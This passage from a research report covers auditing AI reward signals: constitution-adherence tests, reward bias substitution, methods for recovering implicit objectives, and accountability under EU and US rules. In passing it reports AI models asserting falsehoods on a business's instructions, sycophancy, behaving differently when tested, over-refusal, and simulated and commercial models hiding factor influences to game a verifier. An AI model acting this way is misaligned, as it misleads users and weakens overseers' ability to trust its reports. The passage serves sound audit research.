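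This test is easy to pass because the model grades its own responses, so a failure is more informative than a pass. The researchers chose prompts that would produce a mix of good and bad responses, so the scores don't measure how often models comply in ordinary use. Google's figure is especially hard to interpret because Sparrow's rules date from 2022, and a low score for Gemini may show only that nobody trained it to follow them.

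Some low scores came from the wording of the documents. Under OpenAI's text, the model had to prevent imminent harm but also give only disclaimers and generic advice in dangerous situations. Judges therefore failed responses that explained how to perform CPR, although CPR might prevent the harm. A developer who used that wording as a training criterion would teach the model to withhold CPR instructions.

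In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such problems on a much larger scale. They generated more than 300,000 prompts that force a choice between two values, such as following a user's instructions and giving sound business advice. Twelve models answered each prompt, and a judge scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. The researchers used the spread of these scores to find prompts on which the models disagreed. They expected models trained on the same unclear document to interpret it differently.

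The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, using the majority verdict of three judges from different companies. All five models failed on 0.7% of the prompts where they disagreed least and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. When five different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. For some risky requests, helping broke the safety rules, while refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions.

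The opposite problem also occurred when a user asked how to make weapons for self-defence from household items. Every model refused, and the judges passed every response, even though some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others offered nothing. Training on scores based on such a coarse document would not favour the more useful refusals.

Pairs of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of responses. Overall agreement among the judges was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One response outlined a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, as the parent had asked. OpenAI's o3 passed it because it contained nothing false, while Claude Sonnet 4 failed it for leaving out well-established science. The results also depend heavily on how the verdicts are combined. On the prompts where the models disagreed most, all five models failed on 9.7% of prompts by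 majority vote, but on 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough to fail a response.

When all five models fail in the same way, the cause may be their training rather than the text of the Model Spec. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a tension between factual accuracy and presenting every point of view. The Model Spec has a closely related example in which the model should draw up a tobacco company's business plan without moralizing. If that example also settles the vaccine case, the text is clear enough and the models' training failed.

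#### Developers' own assessments

In March 2026 OpenAI published its own test, which uses 596 prompts to cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Each prompt has a short note stating what counts as compliance, and people labelled sample responses to check that the note gave the right verdict. The notes should make judging much more consistent than if a judge had to interpret the whole document, but they also hide ambiguity in the text. Guo and Wolfe suggest a good use for the notes, which is to check whether a model that hasn't seen them interprets the document as intended.

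The judge was GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the highest-scoring model, so some of its lead may come from grading its own style of answer. With 596 prompts, the margin of error is about 2.6 points, so the difference between 89% and 87% could be chance. Each clause has fewer than three prompts on average, so a model could fail every prompt on one clause without much effect on its total score. The prompts also describe simple, everyday situations. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) uses a harsher test. It splits Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents into 205 and 197 testable statements and uses an AI agent to put models under pressure over several turns.

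Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that the model's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals" and that Anthropic will be open about this in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test of adherence to the constitution. According to the summary *Constitutional Adherence*, an investigator model designs situations in which the constitution calls for something different from what a generally well-behaved model would do. A judge scores the result from −3, a clear violation, to +3. This design is sensible because a model that has learned ordinary politeness and caution could pass many tests even if its constitution had no effect.

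Anthropic's later system cards report that Claude Sonnet 5 adhered to the constitution better than its predecessor and that Claude Opus 5 scored "particularly high". These results need outside confirmation. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier card, points out that most of the evaluators came from the same model family as the model they assessed, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Sonnet 5 also remarked significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently elsewhere.

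### Finding the cause of a gap

GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes behavioural evidence, gained by observing a model, from process evidence, gained by knowing how its developer works. Behavioural tests can show that a model departs from its constitution, but an auditor needs process evidence to find out why. Per-principle scores are a useful kind of process evidence. The key step is to run the responses that failed the independent test through the judge that supplied the training scores.

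| Finding | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Careful readers disagree about what the text requires | Ambiguous or contradictory text |
| Readers agree that the response breaks the rule, but the training judge scores it highly | Faulty score |
| Readers agree that it breaks the rule, and the training judge gives it a low score | Failed training |

The readers should include people, because several judge models may share a misreading. If the text is unclear, the developer has to decide what it means before anyone can fix the criterion. If the score is faulty, the editing tests and error rates described earlier are needed for responses from late in training, because a judge that was accurate on the original model's answers may not be accurate on these.

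A low score from the training judge is a reason to check what happened after scoring. The principle's weight may have been too small or had the wrong sign, as Gemma's weight for sycophancy did. If the log contains no similar prompts, the model may never have had a chance to learn the behaviour. If it contains many, and the principle made large contributions in the right direction, the model may have learned to behave well only on prompts like those in training.

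Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a gap that would suit this procedure. Mythos 5.1 was "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". When a system prompt (a business's standing instructions to the model) told it to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the harm to be low. Careful readers might disagree about whether the constitution allows a harmless falsehood on a business's instructions. If they agree that it doesn't, the next step is to score those responses with the honesty criterion Anthropic used in training. High scores would mean that training had rewarded the falsehoods, while low scores would suggest a competing reward, perhaps for following instructions, or a lack of such prompts in training.

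## Finding rewarded behaviour that no criterion names

Training can reward behaviour that neither a constitution nor a criterion mentions. The tests so far check only for things mentioned in one or the other, and an auditor can look for the cause of a failure only after noticing it.

Suppose a training judge gives slightly higher helpfulness scores to answers that open by praising the question, and no criterion covers praise. The praise adds 0.05 to the helpfulness score, which has a weight of 0.6, so it adds 0.03 to the reward. If the responses in a group are otherwise equally good, praise alone determines their advantages, and GRPO magnifies the small gap. The log attributes the whole update to helpfulness. The contributions add up exactly to the gap in reward, so an auditor can't tell from the arithmetic that a behaviour is missing from the list of criteria.

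Evaluators who compare responses without seeing the criteria may sense that something is wrong, as when the panel in the previous section preferred the untrained model. The auditor still has to find out which behaviour the reward encouraged.

### When a fix moves the problem

Developers who discover an unwanted behaviour usually add a penalty for it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that this can push the model towards a different unwanted behaviour. Features such as length, a confident tone and flattery carry some information about quality and are correlated with one another, so reward models learn to give higher scores for several of them. If a penalty stops longer answers from scoring higher, the model being trained can still raise its reward through the other features.

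The simplest case in the paper shows what determines the outcome. The reward gives one point for each unit of length, confidence and quality, and the fix removes the credit for length. If these features follow bell curves in the starting model's responses, then

change in average confidence = −(covariance of length and confidence) / β

change in average quality = −(covariance of length and quality) / β

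Here β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point, and a covariance is positive when two features rise together. Suppose β is 1 and response length has a covariance of −0.3 with confidence and 0.2 with quality, so longer responses tend to be less confident but better. Removing the credit for length then raises confidence by 0.3 and lowers quality by 0.2.

Both covariances describe the starting model's responses and may be different for a benchmark made of other responses. The same corrected reward can therefore get the same benchmark results whether it improves a model or damages it. The researchers prove that no measure calculated from such a benchmark can distinguish these outcomes, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every response. The proof depends on the benchmark's responses differing from the starting model's. An auditor who has samples from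 that model and knows β can estimate the effects by reweighting the samples, but the estimate is unreliable if training favours responses the model rarely writes. Training logs are better evidence than a benchmark because they contain the responses the model wrote during training, but someone has to score those responses for behaviour outside the criteria.

Lamparth and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and a Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and ran each setting four times.

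| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The model also scored 56% on the trivia questions before this training, so the penalty caused the decline, not reinforcement learning itself. The model's stated confidence also became less informative, as the chance that it was more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked.

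The drop in trivia accuracy is better established than its cause. Accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only 4, and the researchers didn't directly test whether the model had come to rely more on confidence to earn reward. The penalty may have harmed accuracy in some other way. The researchers also used only one reward model, one set of training prompts and one small language model.

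It is hard to guess which other behaviours a length penalty will encourage. In the training experiment, the penalty didn't significantly change sycophancy. A separate analysis had suggested that it might increase sycophancy, because among eight models' replies to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be at fault, those that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. In earlier work that the paper cites, models trained with a similar penalty became too ready to refuse.

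A correction can also fail on the feature it targets. The researchers tested a published method that fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Averaged over five reward models, the size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all responses on one benchmark. But it rose from 0.10 to 0.12 among responses to the same prompt, which are the only ones GRPO compares. Three of the reward models switched from favouring long answers to favouring short ones. An auditor should therefore recheck ArmoRM's verbosity correction within prompts too.

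Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend measuring the trained model's quality along with at least its length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a second starting model. Even then, a clean result shows only "no substitution within the measured panel". The panel may need to include behaviours that few people would think to write a criterion for. Another audit they cite reported that the same Skywork reward model gave extra credit for triple spaces between words and for fabricated quotations attributed to a named official.

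### Working backwards from a reward

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, present Obj-Disco, which turns a reward into a short list of weighted objectives in plain language. It needs the reward for each response and copies of the model saved during training. It builds the list one objective at a time:

1. It draws 100 prompts, has each saved copy answer them, and picks the 25 prompts on which the current list predicts the reward worst.
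2. It shows a language model how the answers changed during training, three prompts at a time, and asks for two objectives that would explain the changes.
3. A judge scores the answers on every proposed objective, and the program selects the one that most improves the prediction of the reward.
4. The program keeps that objective only if a small group of judges gives similar scores from its description, and if its average score follows a smooth trend over training.

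The program then repeats the process and sets the weights by linear regression. If the current list of behaviours predicts a reward of 0.5 for an answer that received 0.8, the remaining 0.3 may come from a behaviour missing from the list, so it makes sense to search the answers with the worst predictions.

This method is harder to use with per-principle scores because, when a program calculates the reward from logged scores, those scores predict it perfectly and leave no error to investigate. The auditor should therefore start from an empty list of criteria, or study one score at a time, such as by looking for what predicts the honesty score. If the developer added an ordinary reward model to the rule scores, as Sparrow's developers did, the auditor can apply the method to that model alone.

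Chen and colleagues first tested Obj-Disco on rewards they had built from three known objectives, such as thoroughness, clarity and family-friendly language. They then trained new models on the lists of objectives that Obj-Disco recovered. These models consistently achieved more than 90% of the average true reward of models trained on the true reward, both in this test and with open-source reward models.

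That ratio can be high even when the list is poor. Suppose the untrained model earns 0.70, training on the true reward raises this to 0.80, and training on the recovered list raises it to 0.74. The ratio is 92.5%, although the list produced only 40% of the improvement. Results were more modest in a study with people, in which 16 participants made 480 choices about which of four responses most resembled one from the original trained model. They chose the response from the model trained on Obj-Disco's list 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for a model trained on a list that a language model had proposed in a single step and 20.6% for the untrained model.

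The most relevant test for an auditor used a reward model intended to promote helpfulness. In 58.8% of 34 runs, Obj-Disco found at least one objective that a judge classed as misaligned, such as "Increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". The single-step method never did. Choosing from a fixed list of 15 objectives succeeded in 44.1% of runs, and its difference from Obj-Disco could be due to chance. Repeating the Obj-Disco search is clearly worthwhile, because a single run would miss the problem about two times in five, but if runs are independent, three would all miss it only about 7% of the time.

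### Working backwards from preferences

Outsiders rarely have a developer's saved models, but the method in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) needs only pairs of responses labelled by which one someone preferred. An auditor could also use pairs from a training log, labelled by which response received the higher reward.

A language model reads each pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles and keeps one at random from each group. A language model then applies every remaining principle to every pair and records which response, if either, the principle favours. The program drops principles that get more labels wrong than right or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and ranks the rest by the number right minus the number wrong.

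This ranking favours common behaviours over more consistently preferred ones. On PRISM, the principle of choosing the "overly lengthy" response was relevant to 96.9% of pairs and matched the label in 57.7% of those, giving about 15 more correct labels than incorrect ones per 100 pairs. Choosing the response with a numbered list matched the label 71.6% of the time, but the principle was relevant to only 17.7% of pairs, so the net gain was about 8. A rare but serious behaviour would rank even lower or fall below the 10% cutoff. When Findeis and colleagues searched for biases, they skipped the automatic filter and picked suspicious principles by hand from 400 candidates, which is the better approach for an audit.

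The researchers tested the method by giving the recovered principles to a language model and checking how well it reproduced the labels. They started with artificial preferences, such as cats over dogs and green over blue, and the recovered principles often matched the real ones closely. They then took human preferences from the AlpacaEval dataset and reversed every label, so that a model's default choices would usually be wrong. Using principles recovered from 65 pairs, GPT-4o matched the reversed labels on 65 new pairs 66% of the time, compared with 27% without any principles.

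With the original labels, the principles made little difference, because GPT-4o's choices already matched people's. High agreement on ordinary preferences is therefore weak evidence that a list of principles is right, since the model may have chosen the same answers without it.

### Searching inside a reward model

Both methods use a language model to generate guesses about what the reward favours. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, look for patterns first and name them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers trained one on web text, inserted it halfway through a language model's layers, and trained the result as a reward model on ordinary preference pairs. The reward is a weighted sum of the features' strengths,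 so an auditor can calculate a feature's contribution in the same way as a principle's. The version built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response.

GPT-4o named the features, such as profanity, ethical considerations, and calculations and programming, by reading texts that activated them. Features that were rarely active in the sample have no names. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weights of some safety features, rewards shifted substantially on the targeted data and barely moved elsewhere. That supports the names of those features, but every name needs the editing tests described earlier, since a feature can respond to more than its name suggests. Zhang and colleagues report that their design does better on benchmarks than conventional reward models, but it has to be in place before training, so an auditor can't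 use it to inspect a finished reward model.

A cruder search scores every possible one-token answer to a question about values, so nobody has to guess in advance which words matter. Researchers who did this with ten open-source reward models found that models trained for similar purposes ranked the answers quite differently. The models also overvalued common tokens and in some cases showed biases about identity groups. The results also depended significantly on the question's wording, so a single wording can't establish what a reward model values. One token is also too short to reveal padding or an invented quotation.

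### Comparing the recovered list with the constitution

The auditor can sort recovered objectives by whether the constitution names them, contradicts them or doesn't mention them. For example, imagine a constitution that asks for clear practical advice, forbids encouraging crime and doesn't mention length. One run of Obj-Disco on the helpfulness reward model would then sort like this:

| Recovered objective | Weight | Constitution | Next step |
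|---|---|---|---|
| More specific and clearer practical advice | 0.35 | Named | Check that a criterion covers it |
| More permissive discussion of illegal or unethical acts | 0.08 | Contradicted | Confirm it, then find which score rewards it |
| Longer responses | 0.27 | Unmentioned | Ask the developer whether it is intended |

Permissiveness has a small weight but can still decide close comparisons, so it should not be ignored. Objectives that the constitution doesn't mention require the most judgement. Longer answers, for example, may be more thorough or just padded, and the developer should be able to say which the reward was meant to encourage. An objective that the constitution does mention may also lack a criterion. The reweighting experiments, for instance, left out many items from Claude's constitution.

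An auditor should also check which of the constitution's principles are missing from the recovered list. The reward may never have encouraged them, or the model may have followed them from the start, so Obj-Disco had no change during training to detect.

### Many lists can fit the same preferences

All this sorting assumes that the recovered list is right, but quite different lists can predict the same choices. Suppose that in 95 of 100 pairs the longer answer is also the more detailed one, and that people choose the more detailed answer in 80 pairs. The principle "choose the more detailed answer" then predicts 80 choices correctly. "Choose the longer answer" predicts between 75 and 85, because the two principles disagree on only five pairs. Yet an auditor would conclude from the first principle that people value substance, and from the second that they reward padding. Adding more pairs of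 the same kind would distinguish the principles only slowly, so it is better to write new pairs in which the longer answer is less detailed.

In Obj-Disco's own results, the lists differed between runs on the same helpfulness reward. One run listed more permissive discussion of illegal acts, which contradicts our imagined constitution. Another listed "Reduce explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities" (weight 0.03), which supports the constitution, but also listed more biased language. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that "Different runs may therefore produce varied sets of objectives". An auditor should publish the results of every run, because anyone who could choose just one could make the reward look either safe or dangerous.

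Findeis and colleagues write that they "do not show causality", so a principle that reproduces people's choices may not have influenced them. The researchers call the existence of many equally good explanations the *Rashomon effect*, a term the statistician Leo Breiman used for the same problem in other models. They warn that someone could pick whichever explanation suits a prejudice about a demographic group. They also say that their method is very unlikely to find every harmful bias, so a dataset may contain harmful biases even if the method lists none.

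They still think a harmful principle that fits the data deserves attention, because a reward model trained on that data could learn it whatever the annotators had in mind. This reasoning works well for an auditor, who doesn't need to know why the annotators made their choices. The auditor needs to know whether a behaviour raises the reward, which they can test by editing responses and rescoring them, and whether training on that reward produces more of the behaviour, which takes another training run to test.

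Chen and colleagues ran such experiments by training models on recovered lists. The results show that a list can produce similar behaviour, but a different list might have done so equally well. In one run, Obj-Disco had found an objective to describe illegal activity in more detail. To try to repair this, the researchers replaced it with an objective to reduce help with illegal or harmful acts, trained a model on the edited list, and ran Obj-Disco on that model ten times. None of the runs found a misaligned objective. If the earlier detection rate still applied, the chance of ten misses in a row would be about 1 in 7,000.

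The repair probably worked, but it doesn't clearly show that the original reward encouraged the behaviour. The new model trained only on the edited list, so its training also left out anything else the original reward model had rewarded. A stricter experiment would keep the original reward, subtract a penalty for the one objective and compare the resulting model with one trained without the penalty. If the behaviour declined, the auditor would have good evidence that the original reward had encouraged it. But penalising one behaviour is also the kind of fix that made the Llama model worse at trivia, so the auditor would have to search the new model's responses again for any behaviour that had replaced it.

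## Making developers answer for the scores and weights

An auditor may find that a reward encourages flattery, or that nobody can defend a weight, but the developer can ignore the finding unless someone has the power to demand a response. Political scientists have long studied this kind of power over governments. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a *forum*, such as a minister, journalist, parliament, court or audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

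Bovens includes possible consequences in accountability because they distinguish it from just handing over information. These consequences can include fines, bad publicity or a forum's power to veto a decision. The obligation to explain can be informal or self-imposed, as when an organisation volunteers for an audit.

A developer that published every score and weight would be transparent but not yet accountable by this definition, because it wouldn't have to answer to anyone in particular. Inviting the public to help write a constitution doesn't make it accountable either. Bovens treats consultation as an input to a decision, whereas accountability comes after the decision.

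OpenAI's withdrawal of its sycophantic update in 2025 had some of these elements. The company publicly explained what had gone wrong and suffered bad publicity. But it chose what to disclose, and no forum had a clear right to ask how much weight the thumbs-up signal had received or who had approved it.

### What a score log can supply

Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, says that holding someone to account involves establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, setting and applying standards, and building the capacity to sanction. A log of per-principle scores helps with some of this work.

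| Task | What the log supplies | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Establish the facts | Scores, weights and advantages | Assurance that the log is complete and unaltered |
| Assign causality and responsibility | Which principle moved an update | Who chose the weight, and why |
| Apply standards | The wording of each criterion | A constitution or law to compare it with |
| Impose consequences | Nothing | A board, regulator, court or customer with power over the developer |

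Developers write their own logs, so they could leave out an embarrassing training run or change scores later. One safeguard is to compute a short code called a cryptographic hash from each day's log and give it to an outsider. If anyone alters the log afterward, its hash will no longer match the outsider's copy. The hash doesn't prove the log was accurate to begin with, so the auditor should also rerun the judge on a random sample of logged responses and recalculate their rewards.

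Assigning responsibility requires knowing who made each decision and why. A log can record that honesty had a weight of 0.3 at step 4,000 without recording who approved that weight, what alternatives they considered or what they expected it to do. The developer should record those decisions separately, including who approved any weights that a program fitted. Otherwise, if a forum asks for a justification two years later, there may be nobody left at the company who can give one.

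The standards need scrutiny too, because a developer could follow a bad constitution perfectly. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) presents a method for drawing principles from people's reasons and values, and criteria for evaluating those principles. It takes generality, clarity and coherence from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, takes feasibility, constancy and faithfulness from work on constitutional design, and adds moral grounding. A forum could apply several of these criteria to weights. For instance, weights that an algorithm changes throughout training may do badly on constancy and clarity, even if they produce a better model.

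*Public Constitutional AI* (2024), a legal argument for AI constitutions with public input, says audits could provide an "objective, empirical basis" for judging whether a system follows constitutional principles, and so build trust and strengthen accountability. "Objective" is too strong, given how often judge models disagreed about compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec. The article also acknowledges that smaller or less developed countries may lack the legal or technical capacity to enforce such a regime, and that its status under the US First Amendment is hard to predict.

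### Who needs which access

A forum's access limits how well it can question developers. Developers could offer outsiders three broad levels of access, and each includes those above it in the table.

| Access | What an outsider can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and weights | Whether a criterion distorts the constitution, or a weight has the wrong sign | How much each principle counted in practice |
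| Raw scores and the combining rule | Contributions, correlations and flip points | Whether a score measures what its name suggests |
| Power to run the judge on new text | Label validity, error rates, and scores for responses that failed a later test | What the model would have learned under other weights |

The power to run the judge matters most, because researchers found many of the faults described earlier by scoring their own text with a judge or reward model.

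*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that outsiders can use that access to find value biases. The researchers studied ten leading reward models with public parameters, using collections of words that psychologists had linked to human values. Reward models built on Meta's Llama consistently favoured words associated with "agency" (roughly, independence and achievement), while those built on Google's Gemma favoured "communion" (warmth and connection with others). To link the bias to its source, the researchers also had to know which language model each reward model was built on. A log of scores might not include that, so developers should disclose it.

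A developer that doesn't want to hand over its judge could let the auditor submit text to be scored remotely. The auditor would then need to verify that this is the judge used in training. A simple check is to include some responses from the training log, since their new scores should match the logged ones apart from the judge's normal variation between runs.

The right level of access depends on who is asking. Internal reviewers can usually see everything, but they work for the company they are reviewing, which can overrule them. OpenAI, for example, launched its sycophantic update despite its expert testers' doubts. A reviewer who could stop a training run over an indefensible weight would have a veto, which Bovens counts as a consequence for the developer.

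*Outside auditors* need the raw scores and the ability to run the judge. Otherwise, they could confirm that a log exists and that its arithmetic is correct, but not that the honesty scores measure honesty. They don't need the power to punish. Bovens notes that audit offices can usually expose waste and recommend improvements but leave enforcement to parliament. An AI auditor could similarly report to a board or regulator, if the recipient can act on the report and the developer can't stop the auditor from sending it.

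*Regulators* need the legal power to demand scores when something goes wrong, and enough expertise, in-house or hired, to know what to demand. They seldom need millions of scores. A regulator investigating bad medical advice could ask for the weights on medical prompts, a sample of close comparisons from training and the judge's error rates on the relevant criteria.

*Affected people* are in the weakest position, because the training log doesn't contain their conversations. Someone who took a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice would learn little from seeing that harmlessness had a weight of 0.7. They need someone to run the response through the training judge to find out whether the reward had favoured such advice. They also need somewhere to complain and an explanation they can understand. If the criteria were public, they, or a charity acting for them, could at least argue that the developer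 had chosen the wrong ones.

### Whether people understand decomposed rewards

All these people have to make sense of the scores. The most relevant experiment predates the methods in this report. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, had 124 people with no background in computer science or AI watch an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent chose which of four areas on a map to attack. It had learned to predict its future score separately for six types of event, such as damage to an enemy fort or a friendly one, and it chose the action with the highest predicted total.

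Some participants saw these six predictions shown as bars for each possible action. Others saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affected the agent's predictions. The rest saw both or neither. Participants predicted each move before seeing it, and at the end they described how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions for accuracy.

People who saw both bars and maps described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither. People who saw only bars didn't do significantly better than those who saw neither, although people who saw bars, with or without maps, did better on average than people who didn't (p = 0.012). The evidence that people learned to predict the agent's moves is weaker. Their success varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group clearly improved over the session.

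The most interesting result for an auditor is about a fault the researchers called paranoia. The agent appeared never to attack friendly units when it had another choice, so its behaviour looked sensible. But it often expected heavy penalties for harming friendly units even when considering an attack on an enemy. All eight participants who mentioned this fault had seen the bars. If half the participants saw bars, chance would produce such a one-sided result only about once in 300 experiments. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the researchers picked this difference from 18 features they had looked for in the descriptions.

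Separate values therefore seem to have revealed a fault that was hard to see in the agent's behaviour, but about seven in eight of the people who saw the bars didn't mention it. A forum that relies on a few board members glancing at a chart would probably miss a similar fault in a language model's reward.

Per-principle scores are also harder to read than these bars. There were only six bars, compared with QA-LIGN's 167 questions. Their labels were reliable because the game's rules defined what counted as damage to a fort, but no such rules define honesty. A better experiment would give auditors logs from several training runs, some with a planted fault such as a bonus for flattery. One group would see the separate scores and another only the total reward, and the researchers would count the faults found and the false alarms. Some logs should include a mislabelled honesty score, to test whether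 a convincing name makes auditors less likely to check it.

### How the choice of checks changes the report

Auditors can't test every criterion thoroughly, so they might concentrate on those the developer says contributed most. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this rule can reward leaving influences unreported. The paper studies language models that report how much each part of a prompt, such as a job applicant's race or experience, influenced their answer. A verifier changes one part at a time, measures how often the answer changes, and penalises the model by the square of the difference between its report and the measurement.

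Suppose changing one part of the prompt changes the answer half the time. The verifier tries three changes, so its estimate can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Even a model that correctly reports 0.5 therefore loses 0.083 points on average whenever the verifier checks that part. If the chance of a check is proportional to the reported influence, the verifier never checks a part for which the model reports zero, so the model loses nothing.

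The researchers calculated the best strategy for a simulated agent whose only objective was its score. The agent reported zero influence for 36.9% of the factors when checks were proportional to reported influence, but reported all of them truthfully when checks didn't depend on the report. Rewarding the agent for each factor it reported made it overstate the influence of factors that had none.

A small change removed most of the incentive to stay silent. The verifier set aside 10% of its checks and spread them evenly, whatever the agent reported:

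chance of checking a factor = 0.1 × equal share + 0.9 × share in proportion to reported influence

This made truthful reporting the best choice for about 98% of factors without any extra checks. The researchers also tried the rules on five commercial language models. When they stated the payoff of each possible report, the models almost always chose silence under proportional checking and truth when the checks didn't depend on the report. When they only described the rule, the models followed the incentive much less. Companies have staff who can work out the payoffs, so the results with stated payoffs are probably the better guide to how they would behave.

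The experiments concern models' reports about prompts, but a similar incentive could arise with reward logs. If auditors test only the principles with the largest logged contributions, a developer has a reason to understate the contribution of any principle it would rather not discuss. This rule also fails when the developer is honest. A harmlessness judge that can't recognise dangerous advice gives every response the same score, so the logged contribution of harmlessness is zero and the auditor never tests it.

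An auditor with 1,000 checks could therefore use 900 on the principles that appear to matter most and keep 100 for criteria chosen at random. Spreading those 100 over 89 criteria would allow about one check each, too few to estimate a judge's error rate. Giving 50 checks each to two randomly chosen criteria would be more informative, as long as the developer couldn't learn in advance which two. An auditor should also be free to add checks for grave violations, however rarely they appear in the log.

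### What the EU and US arrangements require

The European Union's AI Act places the clearest legal duty on developers. Its *Annex XI* lists what providers of general-purpose models must include in their technical documentation, such as the training methods, "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", and "what the model is designed to optimise for".

Those words could be read broadly to cover a list of criteria and weights, because reinforcement learning optimises the model for the reward, and a weight is a design choice with a rationale. On a narrower reading, a paragraph saying that the developer used reinforcement learning to make the model helpful, honest and harmless might be enough. The annex doesn't mention reward scores, criteria or weights. It also requires information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", which leaves room for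 argument about how much detail a developer must provide.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe their evaluation strategies and results and, where applicable, describe in detail their adversarial testing and their adaptations of the model, "including alignment and fine-tuning". This gives a regulator a reasonable basis for asking how a developer rewarded honesty, although a developer could describe its method without providing a log of scores.

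Developers don't have to publish this documentation, but according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, they must give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. Under the transparency chapter of the code of practice published by the European Commission (2025), signatories commit to keeping their documentation up to date and giving relevant information to companies that build the models into their own systems. These rules don't give ordinary users the scores or the weights. In Bovens's terms, the EU has provided a forum and a legal obligation, but it is unsettled whether the forum can demand per-principle scores.

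The United States has relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should check those controls. An independent outsider should assess whether the controls work. An independent board committee should receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

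As written, this is close to Bovens's model. The board committee is a forum that can question managers and order changes, and the outside auditor could supply it with evidence. But the accord creates no regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The companies have since agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, adds that the companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January.

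These commitments don't mention per-principle scores or weights either. They name risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. Sycophancy and overconfidence are harder to fit under those headings, though a company could include them when it monitors alignment. An auditor would then have good reason to examine the honesty judge, but the company decides whether that judge counts as one of its controls. The minimum standards due in January would be a natural place to require a reward log and give the auditor access to it.

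### What developers publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish the principles they want their models to follow, along with some results on how well the models follow them. Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec both say that some considerations should generally take priority over others, but neither gives numerical weights, so a reader can't calculate how much helpfulness would make up for a small loss of honesty in training.

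A developer that publishes a constitution doesn't necessarily train on a separate score for each principle. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* explains that the first version of Constitutional AI, in 2022, used a plain list of principles. The model used them to criticise and revise its own answers and to generate preference data. This process needn't score each principle separately, so a developer using it might have no such scores to release.

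The same lecture describes an early gap between stated ideals and training. Anthropic researchers had set out helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as goals for an assistant. In their 2022 paper on human feedback, they trained only for helpfulness and harmlessness, and said they weren't focusing on honesty because other techniques might work better. Anyone who read the paper could object to that choice without seeing the scores. A short statement of which principles had no criterion in training would be just as useful today, and would reveal few commercial secrets.

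No leading developer appears to have published the full criteria and weights used to train a current flagship model. OpenAI published some of its rules in a 2024 paper on rule-based rewards, but they covered only safety behaviour.

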